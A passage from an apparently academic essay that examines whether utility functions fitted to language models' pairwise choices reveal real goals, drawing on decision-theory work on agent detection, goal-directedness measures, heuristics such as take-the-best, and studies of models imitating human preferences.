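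If they are right, a utility function with a perfect record could still be wrong about the agent's preferences, because those preferences underlie the choices and are not the choices themselves. Physicists can't see electrons, but they accept them because theories that include them succeed in many very different experiments. The comparison suggests that we should similarly want one set of utilities to explain different kinds of behaviour, not only more answers of one kind.

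*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* replies to Dietrich and List. Functionalists define a mental state by how it links inputs, other mental states and behaviour. The paper argues that functionalist hypotheses therefore reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. This gives people who care only about prediction a strong reply to their critics. If a maximizer and a rule-follower differ, they must behave differently in some situation, and the critic should name it. If they would behave the same way in every situation, it is hard to say what the dispute is about.

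The rejoinder works well against anyone who believes in hidden wants that make no difference to behaviour, but it doesn't justify inferring a goal from a good fit. That inference depends partly on what the agent would do in situations nobody has tried, and a few thousand letters cover very few of those. Both sides therefore have reason to run the same further experiments. They would still disagree about two systems that behaved identically in every possible situation, such as a person and an impossibly large version of Block's machine, but no experiment on language models comes close to that case.

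### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. A device description lists how a system responds to its inputs. An agent description gives a goal and supposes that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. The two kinds of description start with equal probability, and after watching the system we have

P(agent | behaviour) = G/(G + D)

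where G is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average for the device descriptions.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move. That makes 24 possible situations with four moves available in each, or about 280 trillion different devices. Each agent's goal is one of the four balloons. In the table, "surprise" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gives to the path, so the description with the lower number predicts the path better.

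| Path | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the straight path, the gap of 6.85 means that the agent descriptions made the path about 940 (e^6.85) times as likely, so the probability of an agent is 99.9%. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it still counts as an agent's path because the blue balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions.

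The random moves show a weakness of the method. Neither description fits them well, but the method still gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, because it only compares the two descriptions with each other.

The conclusion also depends on which agents the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The surprise was 92.1 for agents that keep a single goal and 64.5 for devices, so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the surprise for agents fell to 30.3, and the triangle looked like an agent instead. They accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective.

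Classifying a system as an agent doesn't show that it looks ahead. One of the paper's examples is the policy network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play at a high level without searching through future moves. The network still counts as an agent because "it wants to win" is a very short description, while describing it as a device would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights. The thermostat is a borderline case because its agent and device descriptions are both short.

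A utility fit is borderline for the same reason. The device description is "give the letter of the outcome with the higher score", and the agent description is "choose the outcome with the higher utility". Both descriptions use the same 500 numbers and predict the same letters, so a calculation like this one would leave the probability near one half. A goal gives a better description when it replaces a long list of different reactions, as the goal of reaching a balloon does in a complicated maze.

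### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better than chance a utility function predicts what a system does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

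For each level of success, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible about the mouse. This gives

P(towards the cheese) = e^β/(e^β + e^−β)

where β is how reliably the mouse acts on the utility. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random. A success rate of 80% requires e^(2β) = 4, so β is ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

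(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function predicts its moves perfectly when β is negative.

A mouse that always turns right would get the cheese half the time and score 0. The measure can distinguish this habit from a goal only because the cheese changes sides. If the cheese were always on the right, this mouse and one that wants cheese would both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, since the score covers only the situations the system actually meets. Two almost identical ways of behaving can get very different scores if a single difference in an early move leads to different surroundings.

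They also tested the measure in a simulated grid with a cliff and an unpredictable wind. When they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, the best possible behaviour scored lower for the true goal. More ways of behaving now led to success, so success was weaker evidence that the agent had aimed for it. When they had the procedure search for a utility function instead of giving it the true one, the score stayed high, because the best route led to the nearest target squares and so looked like the pursuit of a narrower goal. Someone who fits a utility function to behaviour could likewise infer a more specific goal than the agent has.

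Means and ends are also hard to separate. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's events must be at least as high as its score for next week's. So a high score for an outcome may mean only that the outcome is a means to something else.

Choosing the target is the hardest part. Any system that always responds in the same way to the same input gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. In an A-or-B experiment, a model that never varies its answers scores 0.69 per question if the target is the letter, whatever its ranking, but 0 if the target is global poverty, as noted earlier. A useful test needs a target that the model can affect and that is more than its own reply.

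### Separating what an agent wants from how it decides

Both methods assume that agents tend to do what serves their goals, apart from some errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn about goals without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which rates how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. Observers see only the behaviour that the two produce together.

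Many different pairs of utility function and choice rule produce the same behaviour. A model that picks a fall in poverty over a kayak may want poverty to fall and choose what it wants, or it may hate to see poverty fall and reliably choose what it hates. The Thurstonian formula can't distinguish these cases. If we reverse the sign of every utility and let the lower draw win instead of the higher one, every predicted probability stays the same, and so does the held-out accuracy.

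Most people would dismiss the second account as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis, doesn't help to rule it out. Friedman had noted that we need something like the razor to choose among hypotheses, because if one fits the evidence, infinitely many do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible account turns it into a program for the reversed one, which is therefore hardly any longer.

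Other odd accounts are just as simple. Given any account that fits, a program can compute what the agent does in each situation. Adding a short step to this program produces a planner that ignores rewards and always takes those actions, paired with a reward of zero for everything. Another short step produces a reward for doing whatever the agent does, paired with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such accounts are always among the simplest that fit, provided that the programming language can express these steps briefly.

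They also argue, without proving it, that the account people would call reasonable is more complex than these. For humans, it would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each offer came from the digits.

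More observation can't solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. A wrong guess can lead to large losses in practice. Without further assumptions, whatever an assistant does on the agent's behalf, it loses at least half the maximum possible amount under some possible reward function.

On the maximizer reading, the result weakens claims about which goal an agent has more than it weakens the claim that the agent has one. An agent that reliably picks the outcome it hates is still choosing by outcomes, and it would change its actions if those outcomes changed. The account with zero reward is also weaker evidence against a goal than it looks. Its program is short because it can contain the sensible account, including the planning, and setting the reward to zero doesn't remove that planning. Someone who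 could read the program might still find a goal in it, since the theorem applies to people who have only the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of knowing what others want. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity that they didn't learn from observation. The researchers call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough to infer a person's goals. One attempt they consider promising starts by assuming that a person is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts the planner to match the person's systematic mistakes.

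Utility fits on language models make an assumption of this kind in advance. The Thurstonian formula assumes that the option with the higher momentary utility is chosen, and under that assumption the answers determine the utilities. Although the answers could have shown that no single set of utilities fits them all, they could not have shown that the utilities measure something other than what the model wants.

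## Simple decision rules that a utility function predicts equally well

The easiest way to see how a good fit can mislead is to consider an agent whose workings we know exactly. Suppose a program compares two hospital plans by asking up to three yes/no questions, which psychologists call cues. It asks whether each plan saves lives, then whether it saves money, then whether it is popular with staff. It stops at the first cue on which the plans differ and picks the plan that got a yes.

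Three cues allow eight different plans, which make 28 pairs. The first cue settles 16 of the pairs, the second settles 8 and the third settles the last 4, so the program checks about 1.6 cues per pair on average. Now give each plan a utility, counting yes as 1 and no as 0:

U = 4 × (saves lives) + 2 × (saves money) + 1 × (popular)

The plans get utilities from 0 to 7, and the program chooses the plan with the higher utility in all 28 pairs. A researcher who saw only the seven choices between neighbours in this ranking could correctly predict the other 21. Yet the program never adds anything up or trades money against lives, and it has no information about what would happen if a hospital adopted a plan.

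The weights work because each is larger than all the later ones combined, so yeses on later cues can never make up for a no on an earlier one. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 would work just as well. If the weights measured importance, saving lives would matter twice as much as saving money under 4 and 2, and ten times as much under 100 and 10, but neither ratio describes anything in the program.

Random errors could reveal that the program is using a simple rule. Suppose it makes errors in 10% of its answers, whichever plans it is comparing. A Thurstonian model that gives every plan the same variance can correctly predict that the program chooses the higher-ranked of two neighbouring plans 90% of the time. But it must then predict 99.5% for plans two places apart, where the true figure is still 90%. Comparing the predicted percentages with the observed ones would reveal this mismatch, but measuring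 held-out accuracy would not.

### Formulas that copy human judges

Psychologists faced the same problem with human experts. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) describes judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. For each judge, he found the weighted sum of the nine that came closest to the judge's ratings. The correlation between the sum and the ratings was 0.948 for one judge, about as high as possible given the judge's own inconsistency, and 0.829 for another.

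Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information to show how much each one mattered to them. The second judge's points agreed well with the formula's weights. The first judge's points agreed less well, although the formula predicted that judge's ratings almost perfectly. The first judge may have had little insight into their own thinking, or the formula may have matched the ratings without weighing the information as the judge did. A high correlation between the predicted and actual ratings is consistent with both explanations.

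One psychologist said they judged how sociable people were by looking for patterns in eight test scores, some of which mattered only in pairs and at the extremes. A formula built to follow this description had a correlation of 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, but a plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. We would also expect this result if the psychologist did look for patterns and a weighted sum happened to give similar answers. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of judgments by another set of clinicians, supports this second possibility. It found that formulas using the spread of a patient's scores fitted the clinicians' judgments better than a weighted sum did, and it attributed earlier failures to a lack of good nonlinear formulas.

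Hoffman called such formulas "paramorphic", a word he borrowed from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, that of calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. He warned that even perfect prediction would not mean that anyone had discovered the mental process. This didn't trouble him, because he thought a model only had to predict well and lead to testable ideas.

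The weights in such a formula can also be badly wrong without much loss of accuracy. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collected five studies in which people made predictions that researchers could later check. It compared the people's predictions with those of formulas that used weights copied from the people, random weights or equal weights. The random weights always had the right sign, so a higher test score never counted against a student. The table gives the average correlation between each method's predictions and the true values.

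| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copied weights | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty's later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
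| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights beat both. One reason is that weighted sums of the same variables tend to be correlated. If X and Y are independent and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y are also normally distributed, an agent who chooses by one sum and an agent who chooses by the other will make the same choice in about 80% of random pairs. So a utility function that swapped an agent's weights on X and Y could still predict about 80% of its held-out choices.

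Dawes's crudest formula predicts how happy couples are by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happily married couples in Missouri, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Nobody thinks people rate their marriages by doing this subtraction.

### Take-the-best

The hospital program follows a version of take-the-best, a rule that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied since the 1990s. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes how a person uses the rule to choose between two options. The person checks the cues in order of validity, decides by the first one that differs between the options, and ignores the rest. A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives on its own in the pairs where it differs. If the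 person recognizes only one of the options, and recognition tends to go with higher values, they pick that option without checking any cues.

One test used the rule to guess which of two American cities had more homeless people per million inhabitants. The best of the six cues was rent control, with a validity of 0.90. New York had rent control and Chicago didn't, so the rule wrongly picked New York, which had 5,024 homeless people per million to Chicago's 6,618. Los Angeles and New York matched on the first five cues, and the sixth, a shortage of public housing, correctly led the rule to choose Los Angeles.

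Despite such mistakes, take-the-best did better than multiple regression, a standard method for finding the best weights, on cities left out of training, even though it used fewer than two and a half cues on average and regression used all six. It also did better on average across 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute this to regression having to estimate more numbers from the same data, which makes it pick up more accidental patterns.

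These contests measure accuracy, but for a utility fit it matters more how often take-the-best and a weighted sum make the same choice. They always do when the cues are yes/no and each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, as in the hospital example. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, looked for such weights in 51 real datasets, using cues converted to yes/no form. They were uncommon, and in 32 of the datasets fewer than 1% of the fitted formulas had them. Even so, in the median dataset, the first cue that differed gave the same choice as the weighted sum in 96% of pairs. With the original numerical cues, the median was 85%.

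The agreement is so high partly because many choices are easy. Suppose one pile of coins has six dollars, four half-dollars and two dimes, and another has three dollars, five half-dollars and one dime. Anyone who can rank the coins by value can tell that the first pile is worth more, without knowing how much any coin is worth. It has more dollars (6 against 3), more dollars and half-dollars together (10 against 8), and more coins in total (12 against 9). In Şimşek's yes/no data, a median of 89% of pairs could be decided this way or were tied on every such count.

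A weighted sum could therefore easily reach the 92% held-out accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o, even when predicting an agent that never weighs anything. We can't tell from this accuracy whether GPT-4o is such an agent.

### Response times and information search

*Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically* proposes a method for separating models that predict the same choices, which uses how long people take to decide and how confident they feel, as well as what they choose.

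In one series of experiments, 415 people memorized four facts about each of ten suspects in a fictional murder. They then judged which of two suspects was more likely to be guilty, seeing only their names and portraits. The experimenters first sorted people by their choices. Each extra cue needed to find a difference between the suspects added about 1.3 seconds to the decision time of people whose choices matched take-the-best, compared with about a quarter of a second for people who seemed to weigh the cues. Because the sorting didn't use these times, they are independent evidence that many of the first group checked one cue after another.

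In *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026) simulated an agent that picks one attribute at random for each decision and chooses whichever option scores better on it. The agent is more likely to pick more important attributes. When the researchers fitted weights to its choices, the weights closely resembled those of an agent that weighs all the attributes. The fitted weights describe how often the agent uses each attribute, since it never trades one off against another. When people can see all the information at once, however, the evidence favours the view that they do weigh the attributes.

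Response times can distinguish an agent that weighs every attribute from one that uses only one. Suppose three attributes have weights of 3, 2 and 1. Job candidate A scores 8, 2 and 2 on them and candidate B scores 2, 8 and 6, so A's weighted average is a third of a point higher. In a second pair, candidate C scores 6, 4 and 2 and candidate D scores 4, 6 and 2, so C's average is also a third of a point higher. The agent that weighs every attribute should find both pairs equally hard, but the agent that uses only one should usually decide faster on the first pair, because those candidates differ more on every attribute.

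Atun and colleagues then gave 54 people 450 such choices each, under time pressure. About two-thirds chose more like weighers than like users of take-the-best, and the rest fitted take-the-best more closely. Some people in the first group were too accurate for any one-attribute rule the researchers had simulated. The others in that group could have been using one, but they didn't respond faster when the candidates were further apart on single attributes, as the rule predicts. For problems with three attributes, the rule predicted a correlation of −0.18 between this distance and response time, but the average was 0.05.

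Psychologists still disagree about how to interpret such evidence. People who use take-the-best should decide faster because they check fewer cues, but Atun and colleagues found no significant difference in speed. In *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, people who used take-the-best were faster overall but slower in one of the four conditions.

Records of what people look up can mislead too. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, participants uncovered an average of 4.7 out of 6 cues before choosing, and there was no clear link between how many they uncovered and which strategy their choices matched. There was no penalty for uncovering cues, so they may have looked at some that they didn't use. Their choices were more informative when the researchers looked only at the 39% of trials where the two strategies, weighing and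 take-the-best, made different predictions. Weighing predicted 60% of those choices and take-the-best 40%, whereas across all trials both strategies predicted most choices (80% and 71%).

*Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004) treats the dispute as partly about degree. In its model, people gather evidence piece by piece. Stopping at the first piece that favours an option is take-the-best, and stopping only after checking everything is weighing. Stopping points in between would explain why many people don't fit either description neatly.

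### Orderly markets without orderly individuals

Two results from economics do not depend on even a simple rule. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people who choose at random can still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises.

Suppose each shopper has $100, spends all of it on apples and bread, and picks any affordable split with equal probability. When apples cost $1, a shopper buys anywhere from 0 to 100 of them, and the average is 50. When apples cost $2, the most anyone can buy is 50, and the average falls to 25. The average falls because shoppers can't afford as many apples, not because any of them responds to the price. The averages would be the same if every shopper maximized the number of apples multiplied by the amount of bread, since doing so always means spending half the money on each. A utility function can therefore predict the group's average purchases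 exactly even though no shopper is maximizing it.

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tried something similar with auctions. They replaced human traders with computer programs that made random bids and offers. When the rules stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the market achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. This restriction prevents the most wasteful trades. Much of the remaining efficiency comes from chance, because buyers who value the good most can make the highest bids and sellers with the lowest costs can make the lowest offers.

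These results are about groups. A utility function fitted to one of Becker's shoppers, who chooses at random, would predict that shopper's next basket badly, so random choice can't explain why one language model's answers are 92% predictable. Twenty answers to the same question could be treated as a small group, but GPT-4o gave the same answer about 90% of the time, so averaging can explain little of that predictability. The results matter more for studies that pool answers from many people or models, because an orderly pattern in the pooled answers may not describe any single person or model.

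### Rules that serve a goal

An agent can follow a simple rule and still have a goal. Someone who wants to lend only to sound companies may check one figure because it usually gives the right answer and they have forty applications to read.

An experiment that Gigerenzer and colleagues describe suggests that people do choose rules this way. Participants played bank consultants who used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. At first, only about 30% of their choices were consistent with take-the-best. The experimenters then began telling them whether each answer was right. Choices that matched take-the-best became more common in a group where that rule was right about 90% of the time, and less common in a group where weighing the cues was right about 90% of the time. Nobody told the participants which strategy to use. They changed how they decided when their strategy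 affected their success, as we would expect of people who wanted to get the answers right.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this defence. It considers an agent that is unsure how reliable its cues are. If very large errors in its estimate of their reliability are likely enough, the agent does best to stop before it has used every cue. Under stricter conditions, its choices always match those of take-the-best, so the paper treats the rule and the optimization as two descriptions of one computation. It would be a mistake to ask which of the two an agent that meets those conditions is really doing.

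I think this defence succeeds against anyone who takes a simple rule as proof that an agent has no goal. It gives less support to the maximizer reading, because the goal a rule serves can differ from the one the fitted utilities suggest. The bank consultants were trying to give correct answers, and a utility function fitted to their choices would assign high numbers to creditworthy companies whether or not the consultants cared what happened to those companies. A rule may also serve someone else's goal. A hospital could install the three-cue program to save lives, and the program would keep using the same cues even after they no longer helped save lives, like the mouse that keeps turning right after the cheese has moved. Psychologists test real animals for such habits by making their usual reward worthless to them.

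### Rule-like answers from language models

Some recent work suggests that systems trained on language-model output or human text pick up similar rules. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), researchers had a language model write many decision tasks and trained a separate system on them. In each version of a task with paired options, the system used the same rules of thumb as people. For example, when neither the order of the cues nor their direction was known, both the system and people weighted the cues and combined them. This supports the idea that rules can come from learning to do well across many tasks, though the system was not a chatbot.

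*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) finds that language models' choices between gambles fit prospect theory, an account of how people depart from expected utility, and that how well they fit depends on the wording of the scenario. It concludes that the models acquired human rules of thumb along with human language. Hoffman's warning applies here too, because prospect theory is another formula fitted to choices, and a good fit doesn't show that a model uses the formula any more than it shows that a model maximizes utility.

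A heuristic can also be made to fit any ranking if its cues are chosen freely. Nine yes/no cues are enough to tell 500 outcomes apart, since 2⁹ is 512. If the first cue is whether an outcome is in the top half of the ranking, the second is whether it is in the top half of its half, and so on, a version of take-the-best will reproduce any ranking, including that of a perfect maximizer. A rule explains the agent's choices only if its cues are features the agent could read off the descriptions, such as whether anyone dies or how many people are involved. For outcomes that differ only in how many people or animals survive, "pick the larger number" is such a rule, and it gives almost the same order as Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities. For a mixture of kayaks, elections and global poverty, somebody would have to write down a short list of features before seeing the agent's choices, then test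 it against the fitted utilities on the pairs where the two disagree.

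## Comparisons with human choices and human text

On the imitation reading, a language model can rank kayaks, elections and global poverty without a short list of features, because people have already ranked such things in writing. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. To predict well, the model has to learn which outcomes people celebrate, regret or barely notice. It can then answer an A-or-B question with the letter a typical writer would choose.

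This would also explain why the Thurstonian formula fits. Suppose the values people place on x form a bell curve with mean μx and variance σx², and the values they place on y independently form another. The share of people who would choose x over y then follows the Thurstonian formula exactly, with differences between people replacing differences between occasions. A model that gave each answer as often as people do would fit the formula perfectly, even if no person had the fitted utilities. A model that always gave the more common answer would always pick the option with the higher mean, so its choices would fit a single ranking perfectly.

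Averaging people's preferences doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. If a third of people rank three outcomes in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A model that copied these majorities would have circular preferences. Imitation leads to choices that fit a utility function only where people broadly agree, or where their preferences vary around a common average, as they probably do for most of the outcomes in these experiments.

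If a utility function fits a model's choices because the model imitates people, then its choices should closely match people's, models trained on similar text should have similar utilities, and asking a model to play someone else should change its utilities. The first two predictions could also hold for a model with its own goals, if those goals were ordinary human ones. Confirming them is therefore weaker evidence for imitation than refuting them would be against it.

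### Choosing between life stories

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a broadly representative sample of Americans. Both read pairs of completed life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers started from 28 basic stories and varied details such as income and age at death to produce 21,270 different pairs. Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. They collected GPT-5.4's answers before the human results were public, so the model could not have memorized those results.

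Two people who saw the same pair chose the same story 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 chose the same story as a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (0.33) and about 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

The model can do this without any special information about individuals. Suppose 70% of people choose one life over another. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always picks the more popular life will agree with 70% of people. People predict each other poorly because each person's choices reflect their own tastes and mistakes.

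Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to separate tastes from mistakes. When people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time, as if they answered at random in 30% of cases. GPT-5.4 repeated its choice 92% of the time when it answered without reasoning first. After correcting for random answers, they estimate that an average of 80% of people truly prefer the same story in a pair. They also estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference in 86% of pairs without reasoning first and 92% with reasoning, with margins of error that include 100%.

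The model's trade-offs were often similar to people's too. The researchers expressed the appeal of each basic story as an amount of income, and the values from GPT-5.4's direct answers rose one for one with the human values (R² = 0.84). When it answered directly, the values it placed on a longer life and on hardship at work were within 50% of people's. After reasoning, however, it valued a longer life, relative to income, more than twice as highly as people did.

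These results fit the imitation reading well, but the researchers had asked for imitation by telling GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American. The study shows that the model can reproduce the majority's ranking when given that role, but not whether it does so without an assigned role.

In other comparisons, models resembled people less. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, chose between delayed rewards one attribute at a time, as take-the-best does, while people did not. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), people and 15 language models could respond to a moral dilemma by choosing a compromise or a reframed alternative. The models picked such options 41% of the time when humans had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. People picked them 60% and 62% of the time. The two sets used different dilemmas, so authorship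 may not be the cause, but the models were responding to something that mattered little to people.

### Copying choices that carry no information

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, copy human choices even when those choices reveal nothing about what people like. In the prompt, they described two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with a one-to-one exchange rate. They then told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone who wants more money would make these choices, so they are no evidence that people like Tenits better. In a second version of the prompt, they swapped the names.

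Each model then chose between a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure amount of 10, 8 or 5 in one of the currencies. The researchers ran 100 separate sessions for each model and version, or 400 in all. The models took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency people had supposedly chosen. The effect size was d = 0.72; by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In every session, GPT-4o's written answers showed that it had inferred that people preferred that currency.

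The effect was about as large in a companion study where the reported choices did reveal a preference, such as taking 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The paper gives that effect as 0.61 in one place and 0.82 in another. The models copied less when copying meant giving up more. In the companion study, the lottery was worth 10, and 37.5% of sessions followed the human preference when the sure amount was also 10, but 17% did when it was 5.

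In another experiment, the models read about a fictitious study whose participants either avoided losses or were drawn to gains, then decided whether to accept coin tosses that could win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains after reading about loss-averse participants, and 0.94 times as heavily after reading about gain-seeking ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 1.26 and 1.07. The size of the fictitious study, either 10,583 participants or 43, made almost no difference.

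A utility function fitted to the answers about currencies would rate Tenits above Tanas in one version and below them in the other. An agent that cared only about how much money it got would have no reason to switch. But the experiment is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the models had just read about the choices in the prompt. The prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", which encourages the inference that Yechiam and Tarabeih call illogical. They didn't test people on these questions, so we don't know how many would make the same mistake.

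Copying also seems to depend on how much calculation the model does. In a follow-up, GPT-4o considered all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time. The reported human behaviour then affected its answers only when the possible gain and loss were equal, so expected value gave no reason to accept or refuse.

### Similar utilities in different models

Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities of every pair of models and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suggest that this is because the models were pretrained on overlapping data, as we would expect on the imitation reading. They add that calling this a "training data bias" would understate its importance, because utilities have more structure than simple biases and make utility maximization possible. That could be true even if the utilities came from human text.

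Some of the convergence could come from a reduction in noise. Suppose two weak models have exactly the same underlying ranking, but random error makes up half the variance of each model's fitted utilities. Their fitted utilities will then have a correlation of only 0.5. If error makes up a tenth of the variance in two stronger models, the correlation will be 0.9, even though the underlying ranking has not changed.

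Models can also share a preference but differ in how strong it is. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, twelve models chose between investments with different expected returns and risks. All were risk averse, but the strength of their aversion varied nearly fourfold.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score possible answers and which developers use to train chatbots. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to give relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama did so for words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference remained when both kinds learned from identical human ratings, and the researchers found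 it in the pretrained models too. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models of various sizes, Llama leaned towards "freedom" and Gemma towards "love", and the gap was generally wider between larger models.

Google and Meta may have trained on different collections of text, which a defender of the imitation reading could use to explain why their models disagree. But without knowing how the collections differ, nobody can predict which models should agree and about what. If both agreement and disagreement can be attributed to the text, neither is much of a test of the imitation reading.

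### Playing another person

Mazeika and colleagues also had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, answer as more than 30 politicians and political groups. A prompt might begin with "You are Joe Biden" and continue with the usual A-or-B question. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The model was the same each time, so changing a few words at the start of the prompt was enough to change the utilities the researchers recovered.

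Most of these utility functions can't describe the model's own goals, since the model would have to want both what Sanders wants and what Trump wants. The utilities it shows without a role could belong to one more character, the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play. But the model could still have goals of its own, just as an actor who can play both a saint and a murderer has their own wishes. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the assistant's preferences are the model's own or another character's, but researchers can look inside a network for preference representations that several characters share.

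Models seem to be much better at imitating famous or average people than particular strangers. Abdel Haq and colleagues repeated their experiment after giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk, work and money. Neither addition meaningfully improved the match with people's preferences. The researchers suggest this may be because the model learned mainly from text whose writers rarely describe themselves.

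### Training a utility function into a model

If utilities can come from imitation, it should be possible to give a model new ones by training it on someone else's answers. Mazeika and colleagues did this with a simulated citizens' assembly. They drew profiles of Americans from census data, assigned each a political party at random, and had Llama 3.3 70B vote as six such citizens on each of 12,746 questions. Then they trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 80% of the questions. For each question, training minimized

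−p × ln P(A) − (1 − p) × ln P(B)

where p is the share of citizens who voted for A, and P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of answering A and B. If four of the six voted for A, this quantity is lowest when the model answers A with probability two-thirds. An extra term kept the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been.

On the remaining 2,550 questions, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. These questions were new, but they came from the same pool of 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The model could therefore do well by learning roughly how much the assembly liked each outcome and comparing the two outcomes in each question.

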